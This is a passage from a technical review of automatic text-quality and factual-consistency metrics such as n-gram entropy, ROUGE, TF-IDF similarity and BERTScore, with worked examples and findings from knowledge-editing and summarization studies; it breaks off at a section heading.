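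*Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) applies the same entropy to computer code and treats higher values as better. This is questionable because good code is often repetitive. Code that handles ten similar cases in the same way may be easier to read than code with more varied wording, and variable names have to recur for a program to work.

Huang, Lei and colleagues (2024) give the most direct criticism in *See the Unseen*, writing that the score is "definitely not the Fluency in our common sense". They add random noise during editing so that the new fact holds up in different contexts. When they used this method with MEMIT, an editor related to ROME, to make single edits to GPT-J, entropy fell from 622.0 to 614.8. They wanted to know whether the text had really become worse.

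Huang and colleagues argue that it hadn't by comparing two passages about the actress Danielle Darrieux. The one edited without noise scores 634.89 and moves quickly through her family, training and films. The one edited with noise scores 622.64 and repeats the word "English", but the researchers find it more focused.

Huang and colleagues' example shows that a passage can repeat a word because it stays on its subject. It is less convincing as evidence of fluency, since the second passage calls Darrieux an American citizen and then says she is not American. Huang and colleagues had no human raters and were defending their own method against a poor score.

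They also point out that the reference score, which measures similarity to Wikipedia text, stayed high. A model that only repeated the new fact would probably score badly on it too. This is a reasonable argument against total collapse, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss of fluency.

*In-Context Editing* (2024) criticizes the score for failing to penalize meaningless sentences and even some repetitive ones. Two faulty texts in its examples score 538 and 572. A repetitive text may score this high because the repeated part is long. On Meng and colleagues' scale, a passage that endlessly repeats a sequence of 42 different words scores about 539, because its n-grams are spread evenly over 42 types.

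The paper suggests adding perplexity, measured with a separate model such as Llama 2. A false fact raises perplexity even in a fluent passage because it is unexpected, so the paper divides the perplexity of the text after the new fact by the perplexity of the prompt and the fact together. Perplexity can help identify nonsense, but it also tends to fall when text repeats, so it is a poor way to catch undetected loops.

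### Distinct-n, repetition counts and self-BLEU

Other measures use the same n-gram counts. The table compares three of them on the Paris passage, the looping passage (one nine-word sentence written three times) and two variations, each 27 words long. A bigram counts as repeated if it occurred earlier in the passage.

| Passage | Entropy score | Distinct-2 | Repeated bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris passage | 466 | 1.00 | 0 |
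| Paris passage with its words in alphabetical order | 466 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Looping passage | 316 | 0.35 | 17 |
| "The" written 27 times | 0 | 0.04 | 25 |

All three measures detect the loops. They also give the alphabetical list a perfect score because it contains no repeated bigrams, even though no one could read it as a passage.

When the repetition rate is defined as the share of n-grams that have already occurred, it equals one minus distinct-n. In the looping passage, 9 of the 26 bigrams are distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.35 and the repetition rate is 0.65. Neither score depends on which n-grams repeat most, and this limitation led Zhang, Galley and colleagues to use entropy.

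That limitation matters within a passage too. Suppose one 100-word passage is a sequence of 50 different words written out twice, and another is 50 different words with the last one repeated to the end. Both contain 50 different bigrams out of 99, so their distinct-2 is 0.51, but their bigram entropies are 5.64 and 3.78 bits. Entropy is more sensitive to the second kind of breakdown, in which a single phrase is repeated many times.

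Distinct-n tends to fall as passages get longer, even in good writing, because common phrases such as "of the" recur more often. Entropy tends to rise with length because longer passages contain a larger number of different n-grams. A generator that writes longer passages can therefore look worse on distinct-n and better on entropy.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, replaced entropy with a count of repeated n-grams, summed over lengths of one to four words. They made 1,000 edits with each method and also tested the edited models' general ability on five benchmarks, including common-sense questions and programming.

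| Model | Editing method | Repeated n-grams | General ability (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 11.1 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 13.1 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | EMMET | 29.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | FT-M (fine-tuning) | 128.9 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 6.3 | 51.4 |
| Mistral 7B | EMMET | 6.4 | 15.3 |

The repetition count clearly detects the repetitive output of fine-tuned Llama 3. On Mistral, EMMET leaves repetition almost unchanged but reduces general ability by more than two thirds. On Llama 3, EMMET damages general ability more than fine-tuning does but causes far less repetition. A normal repetition count is therefore no evidence that an edit has left the rest of the model intact. The drop in ability also does not prove that Mistral's text became less fluent, because a model can write good sentences and still answer questions wrongly.

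Self-BLEU measures repetition across passages instead of within them. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, measures how many n-grams a text shares with one or more reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of a generator's passages, with each passage scored against the others as references. Higher values mean the passages are more alike.

A generator that writes the Paris passage every time has the worst possible self-BLEU, even though each passage has the highest possible entropy for its length. Self-BLEU can also be good when every passage is repetitive, if the generator writes a different looping passage each time. Entropy pooled over many passages, as Zhang, Galley and colleagues used it, would also detect that a generator keeps writing the same passage, but the per-passage average in editing papers would not.

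## How ROUGE, TF-IDF similarity and BERTScore are computed

Unlike self-BLEU, overlap scores compare a passage with a reference text, such as a human-written summary, a list of facts or an encyclopedia article. ROUGE counts shared words, and TF-IDF similarity gives more weight to rare shared words. BERTScore also counts matches between different words that people use in similar ways.

### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to score automatic summaries, and it became the standard metric for them. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams. If the passage has $c$ n-grams, the reference has $r$ and they share $m$, then

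$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

Precision ($P$) is the share of the passage's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall ($R$) is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the passage. $F_1$ combines them and is high only when both are high. A repeated n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in both texts, so a passage can't raise its score by repeating a matching word more often than the reference does.

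ROUGE-L replaces $m$ with the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The table shows $F_1$ for three sentences, with "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as the reference.

| Sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
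| Paris is home to the famous landmark | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The Rome sentence shares five of its six words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 10/12, or 0.83. The last sentence shares only "Paris", "is" and "the". Its precision is 3/7 and its recall is 3/6, so its ROUGE-1 is 6/13, or 0.46. It is the only true sentence of the three, but it scores lowest on every version of ROUGE.

ROUGE scores also depend on the settings used. Some programs reduce words to their stems, so that "tower" and "towers" match, or leave out very common words. Without "the", "is", "in", and "to", the Rome sentence's ROUGE-1 score falls to 0.67 and the true sentence's falls to 0.29. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

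### TF-IDF similarity and the reference score

TF-IDF similarity represents each text as a vector with one number for each word in a fixed vocabulary. This number is the word's frequency in the text (TF) multiplied by its inverse document frequency (IDF). In a collection of $M$ documents, of which $M_w$ contain the word $w$, the inverse document frequency is $\ln(M/M_w)$. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero, although some programs add a constant so that it still counts a little. Here are weights for an invented collection of 1,000 articles:

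| Words | Articles that contain each word | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| the, is, in, to, has | 1,000 | 0 |
| not | 900 | 0.11 |
| home | 100 | 2.30 |
| tower, famous, restaurants | 50 | 3.00 |
| Paris, Rome, landmark | 20 | 3.91 |
| Eiffel, Colosseum | 2 | 6.21 |

The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_w a_w b_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w a_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w b_w^2}}$$

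TF-IDF similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if the texts share no words with nonzero weight. With the same reference, the Rome sentence scores 0.76, "Paris is home to the famous landmark" scores 0.29, and the sentence with "not" scores more than 0.999. The weighting stops "the" and "is" from raising the score, but it also gives "Eiffel" more weight than the name of the city.

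Meng and colleagues based their reference score on this similarity and used the score to check whether an edited model's text is consistent with the inserted fact. The reference texts are Wikipedia articles about other subjects that share the inserted property. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, these could include an article on the Colosseum. The idea is that text consistent with the new fact should use much of the same vocabulary as these articles.

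A passage can use this vocabulary without discussing its subject. If the reference text is "The Colosseum is in Rome", the weights above give "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" a similarity of 0.26 and "Rome has famous restaurants" a similarity of 0.36. The first sentence scores lower because it names its subject with "Eiffel" and "Tower", which don't occur in the reference.

Meng and colleagues multiply the similarity by 100. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 31.9, although it gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in only 22% of cases. The score rose to 37.4 with constrained fine-tuning, 40.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 41.9 with ROME. The unedited model therefore already gets about three quarters of ROME's score, and only the remaining ten points can reflect the edit.

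Two of the scores fell far below those of the unedited models. The version of Knowledge Editor whose output had very low n-gram entropy scored 24.5. Fine-tuned GPT-J, whose output was also very low in entropy, scored 24.6, down from 29.8 before the edit. Heavy repetition makes one or two words dominate the text's vector, so it no longer resembles the vector of an ordinary article. This supports Huang and colleagues' argument that the reference score would drop if a model's output collapsed completely.

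A passage can have a high reference score even if it has lost factual consistency. Rosati and colleagues asked raters separately whether a passage was written as if the new fact were true (edit consistency) and whether, apart from the new fact, most of the old facts still held (factual consistency). If an edited model described the Eiffel Tower as an ancient Roman temple, the passage's vocabulary might match the articles about Rome even better, although most of the old facts would be wrong.

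### BERTScore

ROUGE and TF-IDF similarity give no credit for synonyms. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same but shares only one word with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" means something different but shares two words and scores 0.44.

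BERTScore compares tokens by their contextual embeddings. A model such as BERT or RoBERTa reads the whole text and produces a vector for each token that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about money and a sentence about a river. The vectors come from one of the model's middle layers, because these matched human ratings of translations best. For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend layer 17 of the 24-layer version of RoBERTa.

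The program computes the cosine similarity of every token in one text with every token in the other. It then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. For a reference $x$ and a passage $y$, with all vectors scaled to length 1,

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\max_{y_j \in y} x_i^{\top}y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y}\max_{x_i \in x} x_i^{\top}y_j$$

$F_1$ combines precision and recall as before. The matching is greedy, so several tokens can match the same one. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that finds the best overall alignment, but it did not consistently improve the results.

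BERTScore penalizes repetition less than ROUGE does because it uses greedy matching. Compared with a single copy of its nine-word sentence, the looping passage has a ROUGE-1 of 0.50, because only 9 of its 27 words count as matches. BERTScore can closely match the words in all three copies, so precision can stay high. The TF-IDF similarity is exactly 1, since tripling every count doesn't change the vector's direction.

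BERTScore can also weight tokens by their inverse document frequency, computed from the reference sentences. It multiplies each token's best similarity by the token's weight, adds the results, and divides by the total weight. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting helped with image captions but made no consistent difference with translations.

The last step, also optional, makes the scores easier to read. Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores usually fall within a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a million random pairs of sentences, averaged the scores of these pairs to get a baseline $b$, and rescaled:

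$$\hat{F} = \frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

Rescaling changes a score equal to the baseline to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. One German-to-English translation system has an $F_1$ of 0.943 before rescaling and 0.664 after it, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Two unrelated English sentences can therefore have an unrescaled BERTScore of 0.83. Rescaling doesn't affect rankings or correlations, but readers can't interpret a paper's scores unless it says whether they were rescaled.

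BERTScore values can easily mislead. *RoMe* (Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues, 2022) reports a score of 0.81 for a sentence about the Polish Academy of Science when the reference was about an astronomer who discovered an asteroid, and presents this as a high score for a completely different sentence. But if the score is unrescaled and comes from the recommended English model, it is slightly below the average for random pairs of sentences.

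### Why a wrong name or an added "not" changes the score so little

Each overlap score adds up many small comparisons, and most of a sentence usually stays the same when its meaning changes, so the score tends to change little. BERTScore can also stay high when one name replaces another, because models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words occur. "Paris" and "Rome" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be similar.

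Suppose each word is one token, the five words that the Paris and Rome sentences share have similarities of 0.98, and "Paris" and "Rome" have 0.90 (all invented). The BERTScore is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.98 + 0.90}{6} \approx 0.97$$

Weighting the words as in the TF-IDF example lowers this only to 0.96, because the two cities still match closely. For "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris", suppose the six shared words again have similarities of 0.98 and the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.80. Recall is 0.98 and precision is 0.95, so $F_1$ is again about 0.97. Rescaled with a baseline of 0.83, both $F_1$ scores would be about 0.80.

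Zhang and colleagues found similar errors in real translations from German. They ranked 560 translations by human rating and by BERTScore, where rank 1 is the closest to the reference.

| Difference between reference and translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank |
|---|---|---|
| "German" became "English" in a sentence about language skills | 558 | 131 |
| Monday night became Tuesday night | 413 | 135 |
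| A car "still running in the driveway" was only "still in the driveway" | 299 | 49 |
| "5ft 11in" became "1,80 metres" | 124 | 551 |

BERTScore ranks the example with the wrong language above more than three quarters of the translations, while people rank it almost last. It ranks the height example too low, because the two measurements are equivalent but look very different.

Two phrases can contain the same words but mean different things because the order differs. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have a ROUGE-1 of 1.00, a ROUGE-2 of 0.40 and a ROUGE-L of 0.67. Zhang and colleagues tested whether scores could separate paraphrases from sentences with swapped words like these, by measuring how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one (0.5 is chance). ROUGE-L reached 0.74 on ordinary question pairs but only 0.54 on the swapped ones. BERTScore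 fell less, from 0.76 to 0.69, probably because its vectors depend partly on word order.

Rony and colleagues altered sentences by changing names, such as "Germany" to "England", and by replacing adjectives with synonyms or with antonyms, which can reverse a sentence's meaning. On these sentences, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings of meaning was only 0.07 for name changes and 0.11 for adjective changes.

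### What each pairing of texts measures

The same formula can measure different qualities, depending on which two texts a researcher compares.

| Text being scored | Compared with | Quality it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Source article | Factual consistency with the article |
| Summary | Human-written summary | Choice of content |
| Passage | Known facts | Factual consistency with those facts |
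| Passage | The subject's name | Topicality |
| Each sentence | The passage's other sentences | Internal consistency (no contradictions) |

*FFCI* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2020) uses the first two pairings to measure different things. It compares a summary with its source to measure faithfulness, its term for factual consistency. When it compares the summary with a human-written one, precision measures focus (how much of the summary's content is important) and recall measures coverage (how much of the important content the summary includes). If the human summary contains facts A, B and C, a summary that gives A twice has good focus but poor coverage, while one that gives A to E covers everything but has poor focus because D and E aren't in the human summary.

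Comparing a passage with a single human text also penalizes legitimate differences in wording. *Please Make it Sound like Human* scores its rewrites against human references, using BERTScore for meaning and ROUGE-L for wording. A rewrite could be natural and accurate but score poorly on ROUGE-L because the human writer chose other words.

Comparing a summary with its source can miss a false statement made entirely of the source's words. If an article says "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the Colosseum is in Rome", the summary "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has a ROUGE-1 precision of 1.00.

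When the reference is a list of known facts, the scores don't distinguish a passage that contradicts a fact from one that doesn't mention it. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" contradicts "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" but has a ROUGE-1 of 0.83 against it. "The Eiffel Tower is made of iron" is compatible with the tower being in Paris but scores only 0.62.

Comparing a passage with the subject's name mainly shows whether the name appears. Rosati and colleagues found that edited models often introduced the right subject but slowly drifted to another one. Such a passage gets perfect recall of the name from its first sentence, and a passage that stays on topic may score little higher if it then refers to the subject as "it".

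Comparing sentences with each other is the least reliable of these methods, because contradictory sentences often use nearly the same words. In one example from Rosati and colleagues, an edited model attributes the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. "The iPod was created by Nintendo" and "The iPod was created by Apple" have a ROUGE-1 of 0.83. Two sentences that add different facts without contradicting each other would usually score much lower.

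### How length affects F1

A long passage also gets a low $F_1$ against a one-line fact, even if it contains every word of the fact, because its other words lower precision. The highest possible $F_1$ is $2r/(c+r)$, reached when $m = r$. The table shows ROUGE-1 for the six-word fact "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

| Length of passage | All six words present | "Paris" missing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
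| 27 words | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 100 words | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 200 words | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The 27-word Paris passage is entirely true but scores 0.36, while the short false sentence about Rome scores 0.83. Length can also hide an error when passages are similar in size. Adding 20 unrelated words to a 100-word passage lowers its score about as much as naming the wrong city.

TF-IDF similarity falls more slowly than ROUGE-1 F1 as a passage gets longer. If every word has the same weight and occurs once, a passage containing a fact and three times as many other words has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the fact and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.40. With 99 times as many other words, the values are 0.10 and 0.02. The extra words also lower BERTScore precision, because most of them have no close match in the fact. Without rescaling, this drop looks smaller because even unrelated words have fairly high similarities.

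Using recall alone removes the penalty for length. The Paris passage then scores 1.00 and the Rome passage 0.83, however much text follows. But recall favors long passages, which are more likely to contain any given word. Almost any English text of some length includes "the", "is" and "in", which make up half the words in this fact.

Another option is to compare the fact with each sentence and keep the highest score. The first sentence of the Paris passage has a ROUGE-1 $F_1$ of 0.80, and its Rome counterpart has 0.67. Scoring each sentence separately reduces the effect of the passage's length, but the false sentence still scores higher than a true paraphrase such as "Paris is home to the famous landmark".

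## How closely overlap scores follow human judgments of factual consistency

In most studies, overlap scores correlate only weakly with human judgments of factual consistency. Correlations across individual summaries usually fall between −0.1 and 0.3, though a study of French political debates reports 0.64. The evidence comes mainly from summarization, where raters can check each text against its source.

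### Overlap with a human-written summary

Kryściński and colleagues took summaries from 13 systems for each of 100 articles in CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories with human-written highlights. Five people rated each summary's consistency with its article. The average ratings had Pearson correlations of 0.08 with ROUGE-1, 0.03 with ROUGE-2 and 0.07 with ROUGE-L. Comparing each summary with ten human-written summaries instead of one lowered these correlations to between 0.01 and 0.03.

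In one of their examples, a summary reuses an article's words but reverses who did what. The article says that Brady Olson, a teacher, tackled a student who had "opened fire on Monday morning", but the summary says that Olson opened fire.

People also choose different content when they summarize. In a separate experiment, five people wrote summaries of each of 100 articles and marked the sentences they had used. The articles had about 17 sentences each, but on average only 0.6 sentences per article were marked by at least three people. An accurate summary can therefore share few words with the reference because it covers different points.

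In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues studied XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Three trained annotators read four systems' summaries of 500 articles and marked any words that the article didn't support. In a second round, annotators used the web to check whether the summaries with unsupported words were nevertheless true. The table gives the size of each score's Spearman correlation with the two kinds of judgment.

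| Score | Supported by the article | Supported or true |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Entailment model | 0.43 | 0.26 |

An entailment model classifies whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Here it estimated the probability that the article supports the summary, and it did much better than the overlap scores, although it was trained only on pairs of sentences.

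XSum's reference summaries are part of the problem. Each is the introductory sentence of a BBC article, and it often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The annotators found unsupported words in 77% of these human-written summaries, about as often as in the systems' output. A system can therefore raise its ROUGE score by including a detail that is in the reference summary but not in the rest of the article.

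The system with the highest ROUGE and BERTScore also wrote the most faithful summaries, but among the other three systems, faithfulness fell as both scores rose. Their ROUGE-1 scores were 30.0, 30.9 and 32.3, and 24.7%, 21.5% and 20.7% of their summaries, respectively, had no unsupported words. These differences in ROUGE are not statistically significant, so the reversal could be due to chance.

ROUGE and faithfulness conflicted more clearly in a further experiment, where Maynez and colleagues chose, for each article, the one of the four systems' summaries with the highest entailment probability. Compared with always using the best system, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9, so anyone relying on ROUGE would have rejected the improvement. Entailment is also a flawed measure, because a system could get a perfect score by copying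 the article's first sentence every time.

### Copied and reworded summaries

CNN/DailyMail summaries reuse much of the article's wording, while XSum summaries mostly reword it. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) tested the same scores on both, using 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries from one system and 239 XSum summaries from another. Three crowdworkers judged whether each summary sentence was consistent with the article.

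They also introduced QAGS, which scores summaries by question answering. One model writes 20 questions about a summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. QAGS then measures how many words the two answers share. In one example, a summary of a rugby match says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" gets the answer "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, which exposes the error. The last step of QAGS still measures overlap, but only between the few words that answer each question.

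| Score | Pearson, CNN/DailyMail | Pearson, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| QAGS | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Every score did worse on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. With 239 summaries, a correlation below about 0.13 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. QAGS's small lead over ROUGE-1 on XSum may also be due to chance, but its lead on CNN/DailyMail is too large to be explained that way.

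Raters agreed less on XSum, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 compared with 0.51, but this explains little of the drop in correlation. If alpha is roughly one rater's reliability, the highest possible correlation with three raters' combined judgment falls only from about 0.87 to 0.78. A more likely reason is that systems and people both reword the article more in XSum, so a summary word that isn't in the reference is more likely to be a synonym and less likely to be an error. BERTScore should handle synonyms better, yet it had the lowest correlation on XSum.

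### Comparing a summary with its source

Factual consistency means agreement with the source, so it is more natural to compare a summary with its source than with a human-written summary. Koto and colleagues tested this on 2,000 of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had judged. They compared each summary with the human-written one, the whole article, and each of the article's sentences separately. For the sentence comparison, they averaged the scores of the two best-matching sentences for ROUGE and the three best for BERTScore.

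| Score (Pearson) | Human-written summary | Whole article | Best-matching sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore, recommended model and layer | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore, model and layer chosen for this task | | | 0.48 |

ROUGE-1 fails when a summary is compared with the whole article because $F_1$ depends so heavily on length that a summary of a short article scores higher than an equally faithful summary of a long one. Matching sentence by sentence mostly removes this effect.

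QAGS had a correlation of 0.25 on the same summaries, so plain ROUGE-1 did better when it used the right comparison text. ROUGE-1 also takes far less computation. Koto and colleagues estimate that QAGS would need about 230,000 questions to score the 11,490 summaries in CNN/DailyMail's test set.

The 0.48 correlation for BERTScore is probably too high, because Koto and colleagues searched the layers of 19 language models for the best match with human judgments, then reported the correlation on those same judgments. With the usual settings, BERTScore's correlation was only half of ROUGE-1's. The entailment model's Spearman correlation was 0.43, between ROUGE-1's 0.36 and the tuned BERTScore's 0.47.

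The kinds of error in XSum summaries also favor this method. Annotators found added information in 63% to 72% of summaries, depending on the system, but misrepresented information from the article in only 17% to 20%. Added information often uses words that aren't in the article, and overlap with the source detects those easily. It would be much less useful for catching the summary that misidentified Brady Olson as the gunman, because nearly every word of that summary comes from the article.

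### When systems differ greatly in quality

The strongest evidence for overlap scores comes from *FREDSum* (Rennard, Shang and colleagues, 2023), in which people rated summaries of 50 French political debates for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The Pearson correlations with these ratings were 0.52 for ROUGE-1, 0.59 for ROUGE-2, and 0.64 for both ROUGE-L and BERTScore, with each score computed against human-written summaries.

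The three systems differed in how much text they could process at once. BARThez, an older French model, was limited to 512 tokens, so the researchers split the debates into pieces and joined the summaries of the pieces. Open Assistant was limited to 1,024 tokens, while ChatGPT could process most debates whole.

| System | Mean faithfulness | Summaries with hallucinations (of 50) | Mean BERTScore |
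|---|---|---|---|
| BARThez | 1.80 | 48 | 69.7 |
| Open Assistant | 2.61 | 40 | 71.9 |
| ChatGPT | 4.50 | 19 | 75.3 |

Differences between the system averages alone could produce a correlation this high. The variance between the three faithfulness averages is 1.28. If the ratings within each system have a standard deviation of 1 point, a score that gave every summary its system's average faithfulness rating would have a correlation of $\sqrt{1.28/(1.28+1)} \approx 0.75$ with the individual ratings. Using each system's average BERTScore instead would give nearly the same correlation, because those averages are spaced almost exactly like the faithfulness averages.

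FREDSum therefore shows that overlap can separate a failing system from a good one, but it provides much less evidence on whether overlap can find the unfaithful summaries among ChatGPT's. BARThez and ChatGPT are almost ten points apart, whereas the 13 systems in Kryściński and colleagues' study had ROUGE-1 scores between 39.5 and 41.6 on the full test set. Wang and colleagues used a single system per dataset, so differences between systems could not raise their correlations.

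A partial correlation removes the effect of such differences. If $x$ is the score, $y$ the human rating and $z$ the average rating of the system that wrote the summary, it equals

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

For example, if $r_{xy}$ is 0.64, $r_{yz}$ is 0.75 and $r_{xz}$ is 0.80 (the last two are assumptions), the partial correlation is only 0.10.

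Pooling two datasets can also make a score correlate with factual consistency when it doesn't detect errors within either dataset. This can happen if one dataset has both higher scores and fewer errors. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 2,250 summaries with human labels for different kinds of factual error. Of these, 1,250 come from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 from XSum, according to *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022). FRANK's evaluation method controls for the bias from pooling, and *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (2023) uses partial correlations from the same benchmark to test language models as judges of factuality.

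The gap between the two levels of correlation is especially large in *SummEval* (2020), in which three experts rated summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Across single summaries, *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity* (2021) reports Spearman correlations with consistency of 0.12 for ROUGE-L and 0.10 for BERTScore. Across systems, *Estimation of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings* (2021) gives these values:

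| Score | Spearman with consistency, across systems |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.38 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.89 |
| BERTScore $F_1$ | −0.03 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.33 |

ROUGE-3 may do well because it counts three-word sequences shared with the reference summary. Systems that copy long passages from the article make few factual errors, and they also match more of these sequences because CNN/DailyMail's human-written highlights reuse the article's phrases. Length could explain part of the contrast between BERTScore recall and precision, since recall favors longer summaries and precision favors shorter ones. If these explanations are right, the scores partly reflect copying and length, and they could misrank a new system that rewords the article accurately or introduces errors when combining copied passages.

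### How much shallow features explain

Shared words and other surface features can predict many human judgments of consistency without any check of the facts. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) trained a small classifier to predict human labels from such features alone. It then sorted new summaries into easy, medium and hard cases by the classifier's accuracy and confidence. In the hard cases, the classifier was confident but wrong.

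Every metric in the comparison, including those built specifically to measure consistency, did best on the easy summaries. Even the stronger specialized and prompt-based metrics did poorly on the hard ones. Part of this decline would occur for any metric, because summaries that people mislabeled also tend to end up in the hard group. The result still suggests that a respectable average correlation can come largely from cases where word overlap is already enough to judge consistency.

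### ROUGE as a correctness label

Researchers also use ROUGE to label the answers used to test hallucination detectors, programs that flag false answers from a language model. They have a model answer questions from a dataset, compare each answer with the dataset's short reference answer, and label it a hallucination if ROUGE-L is below a threshold. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier papers that used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5.

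Correct answers can fail this test simply because they are full sentences. For example, if the question is "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" and the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can fail.

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.00 | Correct | Correct |
| It is in Paris | 0.40 | Correct | Hallucination |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 0.29 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
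| Rome | 0.00 | Hallucination | Hallucination |

With a one-word reference, no answer of six or more words can reach a ROUGE-L of 0.3, even if it is correct. Wrong answers can also pass. If the reference is "the Eiffel Tower", the answer "the Tokyo Tower" scores 0.67 and counts as correct at either threshold.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared labels at the 0.3 threshold with human judgments of 200 answers. Three people judged each answer and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. ROUGE caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Its overall agreement with people was 0.14. A language model judge, GPT-4o mini, also caught 96%, and 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed, so ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers is probably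 lower.

These labels can change which detectors seem to work. *The Illusion of Progress* measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5. One simple detector flags answers that the model assigned a high perplexity. For Mistral-7B's answers to one set of questions, its AUROC was 0.85 with ROUGE labels but only 0.58 with GPT-4o mini's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the lower value. Relative to the original 0.85, the drop is 31%.

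For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same detector's average AUROC over three datasets barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. Differences between the two kinds of label also tended to shrink when the prompt included five example answers, probably because the models then wrote short answers in the same format as the references.

Answer length explains much of the problem. ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinations, so a detector that responds to length looks accurate even if it doesn't check the facts. In the same study, simple rules based only on answer length matched or beat several sophisticated detectors.

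Valjakka and colleagues argue that better text matching alone would not fix these labels. They distinguish reference faithfulness, which requires the reference to support everything in an answer, from factual correctness, which requires only that the answer contain no contradictions or false specific claims. "Paris, where Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 World's Fair" is factually correct but not faithful to the reference "Paris", which doesn't mention Eiffel or the fair.

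In one study, a person labeled 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second person independently labeled 300 of them. Their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81. ROUGE-L, BERTScore, an entailment model and seven language-model judges all agreed with the human labels substantially less than the two people agreed with each other. The researchers chose the thresholds for ROUGE-L and BERTScore by cross-validation, so poor thresholds are unlikely to be the main reason for the lower agreement. Methods that strictly required support from the reference mostly erred by flagging correct answers. Most of the language-model judges improved when the researchers instructed them to judge factual correctness instead.

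### Whether overlap follows topicality better

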